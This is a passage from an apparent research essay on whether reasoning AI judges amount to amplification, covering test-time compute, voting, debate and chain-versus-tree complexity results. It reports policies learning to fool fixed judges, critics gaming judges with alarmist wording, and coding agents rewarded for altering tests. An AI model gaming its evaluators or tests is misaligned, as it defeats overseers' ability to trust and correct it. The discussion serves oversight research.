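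*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used generative verifiers to supply the reward in subjects beyond the usual mathematics and code. Its verifier compares each response with a reference answer, and the reward is the verifier's confidence that the two agree. The researchers trained it without written rationales. Having a reference answer makes the judge's job much easier, since it has to recognise a correct answer rather than find one. But relying on one also gives up most of what made these judges resemble amplification, and the method works only where someone already knows the answer.

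*Beyond Length Scaling* comes closer to testing the judge's own reasoning. The researchers had several judges rank a policy's answers, then trained the policy on the ranked pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no live scoring. On two instruction-following tests, the policy's average win rate rose from 5.3% to 12.1% with the mixed judge and to 12.0% with FARE-8B, a rival reasoning judge. On mathematics, the two policies reached 46.4% and 45.8% respectively. The mixed judge had led FARE-8B by 3.5 points on the judging benchmarks, but very little of that lead carried over to the policies. The policy learned from a fixed set of ranked answers, so training could not uncover new answers that the judge overrates.

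## Three views of what deliberation recovers

Reasoning judges keep some parts of amplification, such as the intermediate steps and multiple copies, but drop others, most importantly the person who combines the subanswers. People disagree about how much the missing parts matter. On the equivalence view, they hardly matter, and a judge that reasons before it scores is an amplified judge. On the partial view, reasoning makes a judge more capable and reliable, but training can still exploit it, and the policy may still have information the judge lacks. On the sceptical view, a reasoning judge isn't amplified, because it lacks the parts that made amplification's overseer trustworthy.

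Few researchers describe their position in these terms. A team at Google DeepMind comes closest, with something like the partial view. The equivalence view is a reconstruction from general writing about reasoning models and from judge builders' claims about their own systems. Nobody seems to have stated the sceptical view in full. Its parts come from the 2018 paper on amplification and a 2026 critique of AI judges.

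### A judge that thinks is an amplified judge

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues required only that working with copies of X help "at all", even if inefficiently. A judge whose verdicts improve when it writes a critique first meets that requirement. They also allowed the copies to run one after another, because many tasks are hard to split into parallel parts. A long stretch of written reasoning looks much like this, with one model repeatedly reading its own text and adding to it.

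They also counted it as an advantage that the trained X need not keep the tree, since solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole. This is the weaker part of the argument for accepting a judge whose reasoning doesn't branch. The point applies to X, which learns from the tree, whereas a judge takes the tree's place and supplies the training signal.

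Even the person at the top could possibly be replaced. When discussing their transit example, Christiano and colleagues said that a final copy of X could use the subanswers to answer the main question, and would do better than a copy that hadn't seen them. The last step of a reasoning judge resembles that final copy. Christiano and colleagues also said that with an outside measure of quality, no human would need to propose a decomposition, because an AI could search for whatever predictor worked best. J1 fits this description, since Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded it only for correct verdicts. One can also argue that the human is still partly present. A language model learns from human writing, so asking it to reason at length is a little like asking an imitation of a person to do so, and H′ was also an imitation of a person.

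Some writers describe reasoning models as amplification. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), which cites Christiano's work, draws an analogy to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose neural network looks at a position, suggests likely moves and estimates who will win. A search procedure calls the network thousands of times to explore moves and countermoves, and it picks better moves than the network would alone. The network then learns to predict the search's results, and the improved network guides the next search. The essay suggests doing the same with a language model. Long reasoning like that of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 would be the amplification, and distillation would train a new model to give the final answer without the hidden reasoning.

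The essay says it is "not at all clear whether this would work". Progress might level off quickly, or each new model might have to be much larger than the last to absorb what the previous one worked out slowly.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, defines amplification most broadly, as spending more resources on a given model to improve its performance. This includes letting the model think longer or running many copies, and evaluating the results with similar intensity to keep the best. Nearly every reasoning judge would fit this definition, and DeepSeek's would fit both parts of it because it uses many runs and a filter. In the scenario, the loop works first on mathematics and code, which have correct answers to check against, and spreads to other work once models become good at judging subjective things such as the quality of a report. The scenario is a forecast in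 story form, so it isn't evidence that judges will become that good.

The empirical part of the case comes from work on building judges. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that reasoning before scoring made judges more accurate in a range of domains, that they could use extra computation both to reason for longer and to sample in parallel, and that they learned to reason without examples to copy. It also reports using the judges' feedback to train other models. The case further assumes that a model trained this way makes a better judge, which can then be used to train the next model.

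The equivalence view mostly explains how models could become more capable. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training signal on hard tasks both to let machine learning do new things and to specify complicated goals well enough that a system wouldn't pursue a poor substitute for them. The equivalence view has much less to offer for the second purpose. *AI 2027* itself illustrates this gap. Its fictional Agent-3, the product of iterated distillation and amplification, is a superhuman programmer that aims at what looks good to its developer rather than what is good.

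### Better judgement, but the same openings for exploitation

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods that aim at oversight as good as a human could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for its output and had unlimited ability to reflect. Longer thinking brings a judge closer to unlimited reflection, but it doesn't necessarily reveal the system's reasons. The paper gives the example of a person trying to decide how good a move by AlphaGo is. The person could think about the move all day without discovering why AlphaGo played it.

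A judge's errors divide in a similar way. Suppose its score for an answer y is

score(y) = quality(y) + bias(y) + noise,

where the noise changes from run to run and the bias doesn't. Averaging K independent runs divides the variance of the noise by K, which is the gain in reliability, but the bias stays exactly as it was. A policy trained to maximise the average score therefore maximises quality plus bias, and where quality is hard to raise it will tend to raise the bias instead. Better reasoning may shrink the bias on ordinary answers, and a benchmark of ordinary answers will show this as higher accuracy. Training, however, searches for the unusual answers on which the bias is still large.

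In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about their team's paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton make the partial view's central claim. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) They hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed provider of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit flaws unless something in the process prevents it, because persuading a judge is often easier than doing the task. A judge that thinks longer is more intelligent but still fixed, so the hypothesis applies to it too. Every policy that the team trained directly against a judge learned to fool it, but these experiments covered only competition mathematics, and the claim about every possible judge goes far beyond them.

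The DeepMind team expects developers to depend on AI judges and doesn't oppose their use. Much of what people want from an AI system is what Brown-Cohen and Kenton call "fuzzy", such as code that is easy to maintain as well as correct on its tests, or good taste in research, which no test measures. An agent can also produce millions of tokens on a single task, far more than people can read quickly enough to train on. The team therefore expects current models to grade the next generation. Its worry about exploitable judges goes beyond wasted training. If a coding agent gets a high reward often enough for altering the tests it was meant to pass, it may learn the general lesson that the ends justify the means.

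Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) add an opponent through debate training, in which a critic attacks the policy's answer before the judge decides. They think this has a better chance of continuing to work as models improve than updating the judge during training or constraining the policy. The critic is the policy in another role, so the judge's assistant improves whenever the policy does. Debate also bears on informed oversight, because a critic with the policy's weights is well placed to detect flaws in the policy's answer and is rewarded for pointing them out. On the partial view, then, the benefits that deliberation fails to recover have to come from an opponent.

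The critic also causes problems, because it too is optimising against a fixed judge. In the DeepMind study, it resorted to capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws, and debate training worked only after the researchers limited the length of its critiques. This fits the hypothesis. It also illustrates the role Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect humans to play, which is to design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, rather than evaluate answers directly.

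The DeepMind team doesn't sort its claims under amplification's headings. In particular, the claim that deliberation recovers reliability is an inference from the algebra above and from the common practice of averaging several of the judge's votes to smooth the reward, as Kenton and colleagues do.

### Why a thinking judge may not be amplified at all

The sceptical case starts from the human's role in the 2018 scheme. The scheme had no external measure of a good answer and relied on how a person combined the subanswers. Christiano and colleagues called their method very similar to AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and named the missing external objective as the key difference. Go has such an objective because its rules determine who has won, so Forethought's analogy with AlphaGo Zero leaves out this difference. A judge trained on known verdicts has an external objective for the questions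 in its training set. But developers most want judges for questions whose verdicts nobody knows, and there the judge has neither an external objective nor a human to combine the subanswers.

A further objection is that the same model picks what to check, checks it and weighs the result. If it has never learned that two common medicines are dangerous together, it won't look for the combination in a medical answer, and more reasoning probably won't help. Christiano's scheme for security divided the input among copies of the model, but an ordinary reasoning judge has the whole answer in its context at every step.

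Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that such a judge measures plausibility, because without a reference answer it can only assess whether an answer looks right. On tasks where verifying an answer is harder than recognising a plausible one, which Zhou takes to include most reasoning, some wrong answers will look right to the judge, and training rewards the policy for producing them. Judges from other model families often accepted the same errors in Zhou's experiments, so the problem isn't specific to one model. The 2018 loop, in its original form, avoided this problem because the copies of X answered subquestions without seeing a finished answer that might sway them.

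Zhou's results also give the equivalence view some support. When a judge had to write down its own answer before using the policy's, it rejected almost all the wrong answers it had previously accepted, even though it could still see the policy's answer. The errors therefore seem to come from judging without an independent answer, which a judge that reasons can produce. J1 learned to do so without instruction. But Zhou's remedy works only when the judge can solve the problem and match the final answer exactly, so it doesn't carry over directly to an essay or a plan. Some of the judges that failed also had little space to write, so they are an imperfect guide to judges that think at length.

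The objection about the missing human is weaker than it looks, because the 2018 scheme already let H′ stand in for the human. The remaining concern is that most reasoning judges, unlike H′, don't learn their standards for combining answers from transcripts of a person splitting questions and weighing replies. Training them on such transcripts would answer much of the objection. *EnGRICH* takes a small step in that direction by rewarding judges' critiques for matching what people wrote.

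### Six questions that divide them

Some of this dispute is about how to use a word. The rest depends on six questions that experiments can address, though a single experiment would rarely settle any of them.

The equivalence view holds only if accuracy keeps rising as judges reason for longer and run more often, on essays and plans as well as mathematics. Forethought expects extra computation to help most with objectively verifiable solutions and with tasks that take people a long time. Steady gains on questions of taste would support the equivalence view. An early plateau would count against it, since reasoning can't supply facts that the judge lacks. A plain reward model that did equally well with the same compute would count against both the equivalence view and the partial view, since the partial view also holds that thinking makes judges more capable. Sceptics would have reason to reconsider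 if judges learned to find faults in answers to problems that the judges can't solve themselves, because the judges would then be doing more than comparing the policy's answer with their own.

**Can one long chain of thought replace a tree of subquestions?** Each copy in a tree starts from its own subquestion, so mistakes elsewhere in the tree can't easily mislead it, whereas each step of a chain depends on all the text before it. Christiano and colleagues also wanted the tree to handle material too large for a person to read. To look for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, H would read small parts as needed and delegate the rest. If a single chain did as well as an explicit tree with the same computation, even on very long material, the sceptics would lose one of their objections. Their case would be stronger if trees caught mistakes that chains carried through to the verdict.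 A more telling test for the partial view would be to plant a misleading passage in the material and see whether it corrupts the whole chain but only one branch of the tree.

Voting removes judges' errors only if the judges make different ones. If panel members wrongly approve the same answer about as often as chance would predict, the panel has recovered reliability, as both the equivalence and partial views expect. If they accept the same wrong answers, their agreement is worth little more than one judge's opinion, and the partial view overestimates what panels recover. Zhou's argument predicts these shared errors. When every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, a sufficiently plausible error will pass any vote in which an extra approval never counts against an answer. If judges from different developers still made independent errors on answers that training had made as convincing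 as possible, sceptics would have to explain why.

**Does accuracy survive training?** Benchmarks mostly test a judge on answers that were not optimised to score well with it. The important test is to compare the judge's scores, over a long training run, with a measure of correctness kept out of training. If the two rose together with a fixed judge and no critic, that would count against the DeepMind hypothesis and strongly support the equivalence view. If they diverged, the equivalence view could no longer claim security. If a critic or some other addition kept them together, that would favour the partial view, though sceptics would expect the addition to fail eventually. Because the DeepMind hypothesis concerns only "strong" optimisation, its defenders can always say that a run without exploitation was too short. A fair test would fix the length of the run and the amount of computation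 in advance.

**Can a weak judge oversee a stronger model?** This is the practical question in informed oversight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a critic's arguments help a weaker judge to reward a stronger model's answers correctly. It also cites earlier work on four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. If a judge reasoning alone stayed accurate as the gap widened, the equivalence view would be right. If it stayed accurate only with a critic, the partial view would be right about where the missing knowledge comes from. If its accuracy fell either way, the sceptics would have the stronger case. The answer also matters for iteration, in which each generation grades the next. Faults may accumulate over generations, but a stronger judge may also be better at finding the situations in which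 its successor misbehaves.

**Whose standard does the judge apply?** If a city tells its judge that a bus route for elderly residents matters more than a shorter average journey, the judge's rankings of transit plans should change accordingly and agree with those of residents who have had time to study the plans. If the judge could do this for value judgements that its training didn't cover, that would weaken the sceptics' claim that the standard has to come from a person combining the subanswers. If it kept its old rankings and merely wrote new reasons for them, the sceptics would be right to worry. The partial view leaves the standard to people who write the rules and audit the results, so it depends on whether auditors notice when a judge's written reasons no longer match its actual preferences.

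## How far accuracy rises with more thinking

When a judge grades more answers correctly after thinking, the thinking may have given it a new ability or drawn out one that it doesn't use in a quick verdict. The difference matters because amplification is supposed to keep the overseer more capable than an improving policy. Drawing out what a model already knows improves the judge only once, but the overseer must eventually judge answers that were beyond it at the start. The experiments below all use fixed sets of answers, so no policy could learn what the judge rewards.

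### Thinking on and off

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can either answer at once or write out their reasoning first, so researchers can compare the two modes in the same model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested three small versions, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on RewardBench. Thinking raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. With thinking off, adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised it by 4.5 points and took 4.5 times as much computation as thinking did. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, thinking raised accuracy by 8.9 points.

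These averages hide large differences between subjects. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with and without thinking on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and JudgeBench, another set of answer pairs. Thinking helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy there. It also helped less in the larger judges, which were already more accurate without it.

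Individual cases suggest why. Thinking helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps. It made little difference when the better answer was obvious or the question tested recall, and it made judgments worse when the judge considered irrelevant points.

Thinking also helps unevenly when judges grade actions instead of answers. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to estimate, at each step, how close an agent was to finishing a task in five text-based environments. The error is 0 when the estimates track true progress perfectly and about 0.71 when the two are unrelated. For Qwen3-14B, thinking reduced the error from 0.424 to 0.349. The gain was large in simulated science experiments (0.542 to 0.371) and small in household tasks (0.395 to 0.370).

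There is much less evidence on questions of taste, so the equivalence view has little support there so far. The nearest comparison is the larger J1, which gained far more on problems with known solutions than in agreement with human preferences. But those gains reflect the effect of its training, not of thinking, which it could already do before that training.

### Where the curve flattens

Many recent models let the user set how much they reason, so researchers can measure accuracy at several levels of reasoning. *Tampered ML* (2026) did this with pairs of machine-learning research proposals, one original and one that the researchers had tampered with. The judge had to pick the original no matter which proposal came first. Every model became more accurate with more reasoning, but the gains shrank as reasoning increased. Anthropic's Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other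 models at their best settings, so more reasoning usually didn't make up for a weaker model.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports contrary evidence on that last question. Its judges check whether an agent operating a computer has completed each part of a task. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, a smaller model with more reasoning often beat a larger one with less, at lower cost. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. The record of an agent's actions usually shows whether it completed a step, and a judge can find that evidence by reasoning longer. Spotting a spoiled research plan takes a sense of which experiments would work, which a weaker model may lack.

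More thinking also made some judgements worse. In *OSWorld-Pro*, models sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a small allowance cuts the reasoning short. With more effort, two of the GPT-5.6 models generally got worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, apparently because they began to overestimate what the agent could do. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes more basic failures in open models of the time. Some solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution they were given, and others exceeded their token limit or got stuck in loops. Light training on examples of checking mostly fixed these problems, which suggests that the models already had the ability but were misapplying it.

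A flat curve can also reflect the form of the task, and changing what the model is asked to do can reduce error when more thinking doesn't. When Shen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of another judge, gpt-oss-20b, from low to medium, its error only fell from 0.324 to 0.322. They then had the same model list the objects in each scene with their attributes, and a separate program compared the list with the goal. The error fell to 0.297, although it rose in two of the five environments.

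Developers can also use more computation by repeating a judgement and averaging the scores. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two models write 128 solutions to each of a set of mathematics, coding and puzzle problems, then score their own solutions repeatedly. Even with the best scoring method, the share of problems where the top-rated solution was correct was, on average, 14.3 percentage points lower than the share where at least one of the 128 was correct. The strongest models still have a gap of this kind. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agent tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeds 13.0 points more often with five attempts than with one, so a judge that always recognised a successful attempt would raise its success rate by that amount.

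Two pairs of solutions, each with one correct and one incorrect, show why repetition stops helping. Suppose the judge's scores vary at random, and in a single round it ranks the incorrect solution higher 40% of the time in the first pair and 60% of the time in the second. Averaged over enough rounds, its scores rank the first pair correctly every time and the second pair wrongly every time, so its overall error rate is still 50%. Repetition raises accuracy only if, on most pairs, the judge is more likely to rank the correct solution higher in a single round.

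If p is the probability of ranking a pair wrongly, the error splits into a systematic part, p², and a random part, p(1 − p). Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that the systematic part makes up 91% to 99% of the error as computation grows. A share close to 100% is almost guaranteed mathematically, because averaging drives p towards 0 or 1, where the random part vanishes. The 14.3-point gap is more informative, but it doesn't establish an absolute ceiling, because the experiment used at most the computation needed to score every solution separately three times, and the extra computation went on repeats rather than longer reasoning. Showing the judge several solutions at once also reduced the systematic error, although groups of eight increased it again on coding problems.

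### Problems the judge cannot solve

People can often recognise a good proof that they couldn't have found, and oversight would be much easier if judges could too. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) tested this on olympiad-level problems that language models had failed to solve. The models could not reliably tell a correct published solution from one with an obvious fallacy when shown both. This kind of result would count against amplification. But those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones have reached gold-medal standard in mathematical olympiads, so a strong judge may now be able to handle the same problems.

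In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for a general link between solving questions and judging answers to them. Eleven judges first answered questions, then marked the answers of three mostly weaker models as correct or incorrect. The link looks very strong at first. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8 as a judge on questions it had answered correctly and 32.7 on the rest.

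Most of that difference is misleading. Questions that the judge gets right tend to be easy, so the weaker models usually get them right too. The judges also leaned heavily towards the verdict "correct", which makes them look good whenever most of the answers are correct. Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between solving and judging, controlling for whether the answer was correct. It was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5, and they concluded that the two abilities are largely independent.

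That conclusion is too strong, because a sizeable effect can produce a low correlation. Suppose a judge solves half the questions, and marks 80% of answers correctly on those and 60% on the others. The correlation between solving a question and marking its answer correctly is only about 0.22, yet the judge's error rate is twice as high on the questions it fails to solve.

Judges often accepted a bad answer from the weaker model even when they could produce a good one themselves, and even though they reasoned step by step before the verdict. On MMLU-Pro questions that the judge had solved but the weaker model had answered wrongly, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60%. On creative writing, where human preferences set the standard, no judge scored above 44% in the equivalent test.

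Lin and colleagues' remedy was to show the judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The correlation between solving and judging then rose above 0.5 in 22 of 33 cases. Some of that rise follows from the method itself, since a judge that compares everything with its own answer will be right when that answer is right. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved judging only for models that could answer more than half the questions. It helps a judge use the ability it already has, but it can make judging worse on problems the judge can't solve, because a judge with a wrong reference tends to reject correct answers.

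Training can raise a judge's accuracy somewhat further. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-1.7B to read several solutions and pick a correct one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the 2025 HMMT competition when models of different sizes write eight solutions each and Qwen3-1.7B picks one.

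| Solutions written by | Average solution | Vote over eight | Small judge, untrained | Small judge, trained | At least one of eight correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 36.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.7 | 50.0 | 42.9 | 55.4 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 50.0 | 46.3 | 56.3 | 56.7 |

The small judge chose among the larger models' solutions less accurately than a simple vote before training, and more accurately afterwards. When the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions included any correct ones, the judge almost always found one, although it solves only a quarter of the problems itself in a single attempt.

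However, few of these problems were completely beyond the judge. In eight attempts, the small model solved 16 of the 30 problems at least once, and the large model solved 17. The results on another competition, AIME 2024, look more like the judge recognizing solutions it couldn't find itself. The judge picked a correct solution from the large model for about 26 of 30 problems, while the small model solved only 21 in eight attempts. But a plain vote among the solutions did nearly as well, at about 25, so the judge may just have followed the majority.

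This is still encouraging for amplification. The proposal by Christiano and colleagues needs only a small improvement in each round, so it is consistent with a judge whose accuracy levels off, as long as distillation lets the next round start from a higher level. A judge that can reliably pick out solutions its own model finds only occasionally provides an improvement of that size. The loop would stall if thinking added nothing on problems the model never solves, and whether this is true of current models remains an open question.

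### Checking a few answers or voting over many

Checking should also be compared with simpler uses of the same computation. If writing a check takes as much computation as writing a solution, a developer who could write four solutions and check each one 32 times could instead write 132 solutions and take the most common final answer.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared voting among solutions with checking each one, using Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics and a trained generative verifier that wrote 32 checks per solution. Voting was more accurate at small computation budgets. Checking needed 8 times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Many studies of verifiers compare methods at an equal number of solutions, which leaves out most of the computation used for checking.

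A later comparison is closer. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) studied a verifier that checks a solution step by step and either certifies the answer or declines to. The verifier wrote about 44,800 tokens per problem, as much as eight or nine ordinary solutions. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers it certified were correct, or 87.6%. Voting over eight solutions, which accepted an answer only when enough of them agreed, got 29 of 35 right, or 82.9%. The difference is fewer than two answers in 35, too small to carry much weight. If the budget also counted the roughly 71,600 tokens the verifier read per problem, voting could use 19 solutions.

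Checking now takes less compute. In Buvanesh and colleagues' experiments, scoring random groups of four solutions together was 2 to 7 points more accurate on mathematics and puzzles than the best competing method. It also matched that method's best result with 17% to 41% less compute. They did not compare it with a plain vote given the same compute.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes a weighted vote, in which a verifier scores each solution and the answer with the highest total score wins. If five solutions reach the answer 12 and score 0.3 each, while three reach 20 and score 0.8 each, a plain vote chooses 12 and the weighted vote chooses 20, by 2.4 to 1.5. A single wrong solution with a high score is less likely to win under a weighted vote than when the highest-scoring solution is chosen.

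Generating more answers can reduce accuracy if the judge is inaccurate. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which answers are numbers and the judge prefers those closest to its own target. Suppose the truth is 100, the judge's target is 97, and the answers scatter around 101 with a standard deviation of 2. A single answer has an average squared error of 5. If the judge picks the better of two, the error falls to about 2.7, because its preference for low numbers happens to offset the generator's tendency to answer too high. With a very large number of answers, the judge will always find one close to 97, and the error rises to 9. Halder and Pehlevan saw a similar rise and fall in quality when small language models judged answers to grade-school mathematics. In their theory, the advantage of generating more answers also shrinks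 as the task gets harder.

The strong results for voting matter less for oversight than for solving mathematics problems, because voting requires answers that can match exactly. Toshniwal and colleagues could not report voting results even for their coding problems. But where answers can match, an overseer could solve the problem many times and compare the policy's answer with the most common one. A judge that thinks at length should therefore have to beat this simpler method before it gets credit for capability.

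### Which steps mattered

If thinking draws out ability, how a developer phrases the question should matter too. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can tell which steps in a model's reasoning affected its final answer. To measure a step's importance, they restarted the model 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, they found two steps that read almost alike. The first, in which the model announced that it would check its setup again, changed nothing. The later one, which questioned the position of one point, raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

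A step counted as important if it changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 points, which only about 2% of steps did. Du and colleagues had Qwen judges of four sizes, all with thinking on, look for these steps in two ways. With one prompt, the judges rated each step's importance directly on a scale from −1 to 1. With the other, they estimated the chance of reaching the final answer before and after the step, and the researchers subtracted one estimate from the other.

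On the scale used to score the resulting rankings, chance is about 0.02 and the best attainable score, given the noise in the measurements, is about 0.6. With subtraction, judges of every size stayed at chance, between 0.018 and 0.027. With the direct question, the score rose from 0.021 for the smallest judge to 0.065 for the best one.

Christiano's example of the cup of coffee suggests a reason. If two estimates are each off by about 10 points, independently, their difference is off by about 14, which is more than the change the judge has to detect. Asking for the difference directly avoids this. Subtraction can still work, though. When Du and colleagues trained critics on measured examples, those that learned to predict the chance at each point did at least as well as those that learned importance directly.

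Training helped far more than the choice of prompt. On solutions that ended in a wrong answer, the trained critics scored up to 0.30, about half the attainable level, so the text contained clues that the untrained judges had missed. Some of those clues may be easy to spot, because the decisive step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer. On solutions that ended in a correct answer, the trained critics scored at most 0.10.

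A trained critic with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion, so a more capable critic would probably not find much more in the text. A step's importance depends on what the policy would have written without it, and the text may not show that. An overseer can find out by running the policy again from each step, as Du and colleagues did, but this requires access to the policy and 50 new completions for every step checked.

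## Whether one long chain of thought can replace a tree of subquestions

A reasoning judge works in one long chain of text, while HCH divides the work among a tree of copies. If a chain can do everything a tree can, the judge loses nothing by working without a tree.

### What each could compute in principle

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with n, the length of the input. Five classes matter here, and each contains the one above it in the table.

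| Class | What it contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Problems solvable in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² | Whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets |
| NP | Problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in that many steps | Whether some choice of true and false values meets a long list of conditions |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with memory that grows like a fixed power of n, however long it takes | Who wins a game of Go with a limit on turns |
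| EXP | Problems solvable in a number of steps that grows like 2 to a fixed power of n | Who wins at Go on a board of any size, with no limit on turns |
| R | Problems a computer can solve given unlimited time and memory | Every example above |

Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P. They generally believe that PSPACE is too, but nobody has proved it.

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Under standard conjectures, a transformer that has to answer immediately after reading its input can't solve long versions of some easy problems, such as tracking a ball under one of five cups through a series of swaps. Writing out intermediate steps helps because the model can read back what it has written. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much it helps depends on how the number of steps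 grows with the input length, n. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, the model can track the ball. If it can grow like any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on steps, they can simulate any computer, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

This favours a reasoning judge over a single-pass reward model. But the proof that chains reach all of P uses an idealised transformer, whose attention heads treat the words they select equally and ignore the rest. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for that many steps is probably intractable.

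*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) models the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. On its own, this judge can answer questions in P. If a model gives it a solution to check, it can answer questions in NP. A reasoning judge grading a policy's answer is in roughly this position. If two models debate over many rounds and both play perfectly, the judge can answer questions in PSPACE.

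They illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She also has to say how many lie in each half of the range, so at least one of those counts must be too high, perhaps the one for 50 to 99. Bob points to that half, Alice has to split it again, and after seven halvings only one number is left. If it is 91, the judge just has to notice that 91 is 7 × 13. For primes below 10¹⁰⁰, the argument would take about 330 halvings, which is still manageable for the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge's share of the work can be very small in general, with a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of n. But no existing computer could do Alice's share, which would require counting the primes below 10¹⁰⁰.

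Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger extended this kind of analysis to amplification in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, where he proved that a tree whose members exchange only short messages can solve every problem in EXP. Suppose Hugh wants the result of a very long calculation. He asks a copy of himself what one memory cell contains at step 1,000,000. The copy asks other copies what that cell and its neighbours contained at step 999,999, applies one rule and passes the answer up. Each copy's work is trivial, and the messages stay short because even an enormous step number takes only a few digits to write. If the members can also pass pointers to objects too large to read whole, the tree can solve every problem in R.

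The results for chains, debates and trees count different things, so they don't show that trees beat debates or that debates beat chains. The limit of P for a chain covers all the computation the model does. The larger classes for debate and HCH count only the work of the judge or of each person, and assume that the models helping them give perfect answers, however much computation that takes. A tree that simulated a million steps in Hubinger's way, with three questions at each step, would need about 3 to the power of a million copies if none of them reused another's answer.

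Complexity classes also describe how difficulty grows as inputs get longer without limit, while a trained model has a fixed size and a fixed computation budget. A person can solve a small NP puzzle by hand but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. Irving and colleagues called their results "analogies only". The prime-counting argument is a useful analogy because it shows how a judge can settle a huge question by examining one disputed point. Hubinger's proof is a less useful analogy because nobody expects an overseer to work by simulating a computer one memory cell at a time.

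### The same model with and without subcalls

A fairer comparison gives the chain and the tree the same model and the same context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) makes this comparison using a model that can pause, open a new context containing only a subproblem, solve it and bring back only the answer. If the window grows as a fixed power of n, a plain chain can solve only problems in P. One level of subcalls raises the limit to PSPACE, and unlimited nesting raises it to EXP, the class Hubinger found for HCH.

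The tree's advantage here is memory, because a chain has to fit all its working into the context window, while a recursive model can set most of it aside. The tree's total computation can still be astronomically large. A chain can make up part of the difference by periodically summarising its work and deleting the rest, which makes it as powerful as a tree with one level of subcalls but less powerful than a deeply nested one.

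The same researchers then trained small networks to evaluate 4 × 4 Go positions by reproducing an exact solver's search. The recursive model reproduced the whole search correctly in 91.8% of new positions, and the chain did so in 73.4%. On searches longer than any in training, these rates fell to 38.5% and 1.0%. But when searches were of the usual length, both models named the winner correctly more than 96% of the time. When the researchers also required the written search to be a valid proof, the chain's score fell to 81.6%, while the recursive model still reached 96.9%. A training method that rewards only the verdict, like the one behind J1, would have rewarded the two almost equally.

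*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigated why chains break down on longer problems. The task was to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7. Two copies of the same small network learned from the same calculations, but one read everything written so far while the other read only its current subproblem.

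| Length of the calculation, relative to the longest in training | Chain | Recursive model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

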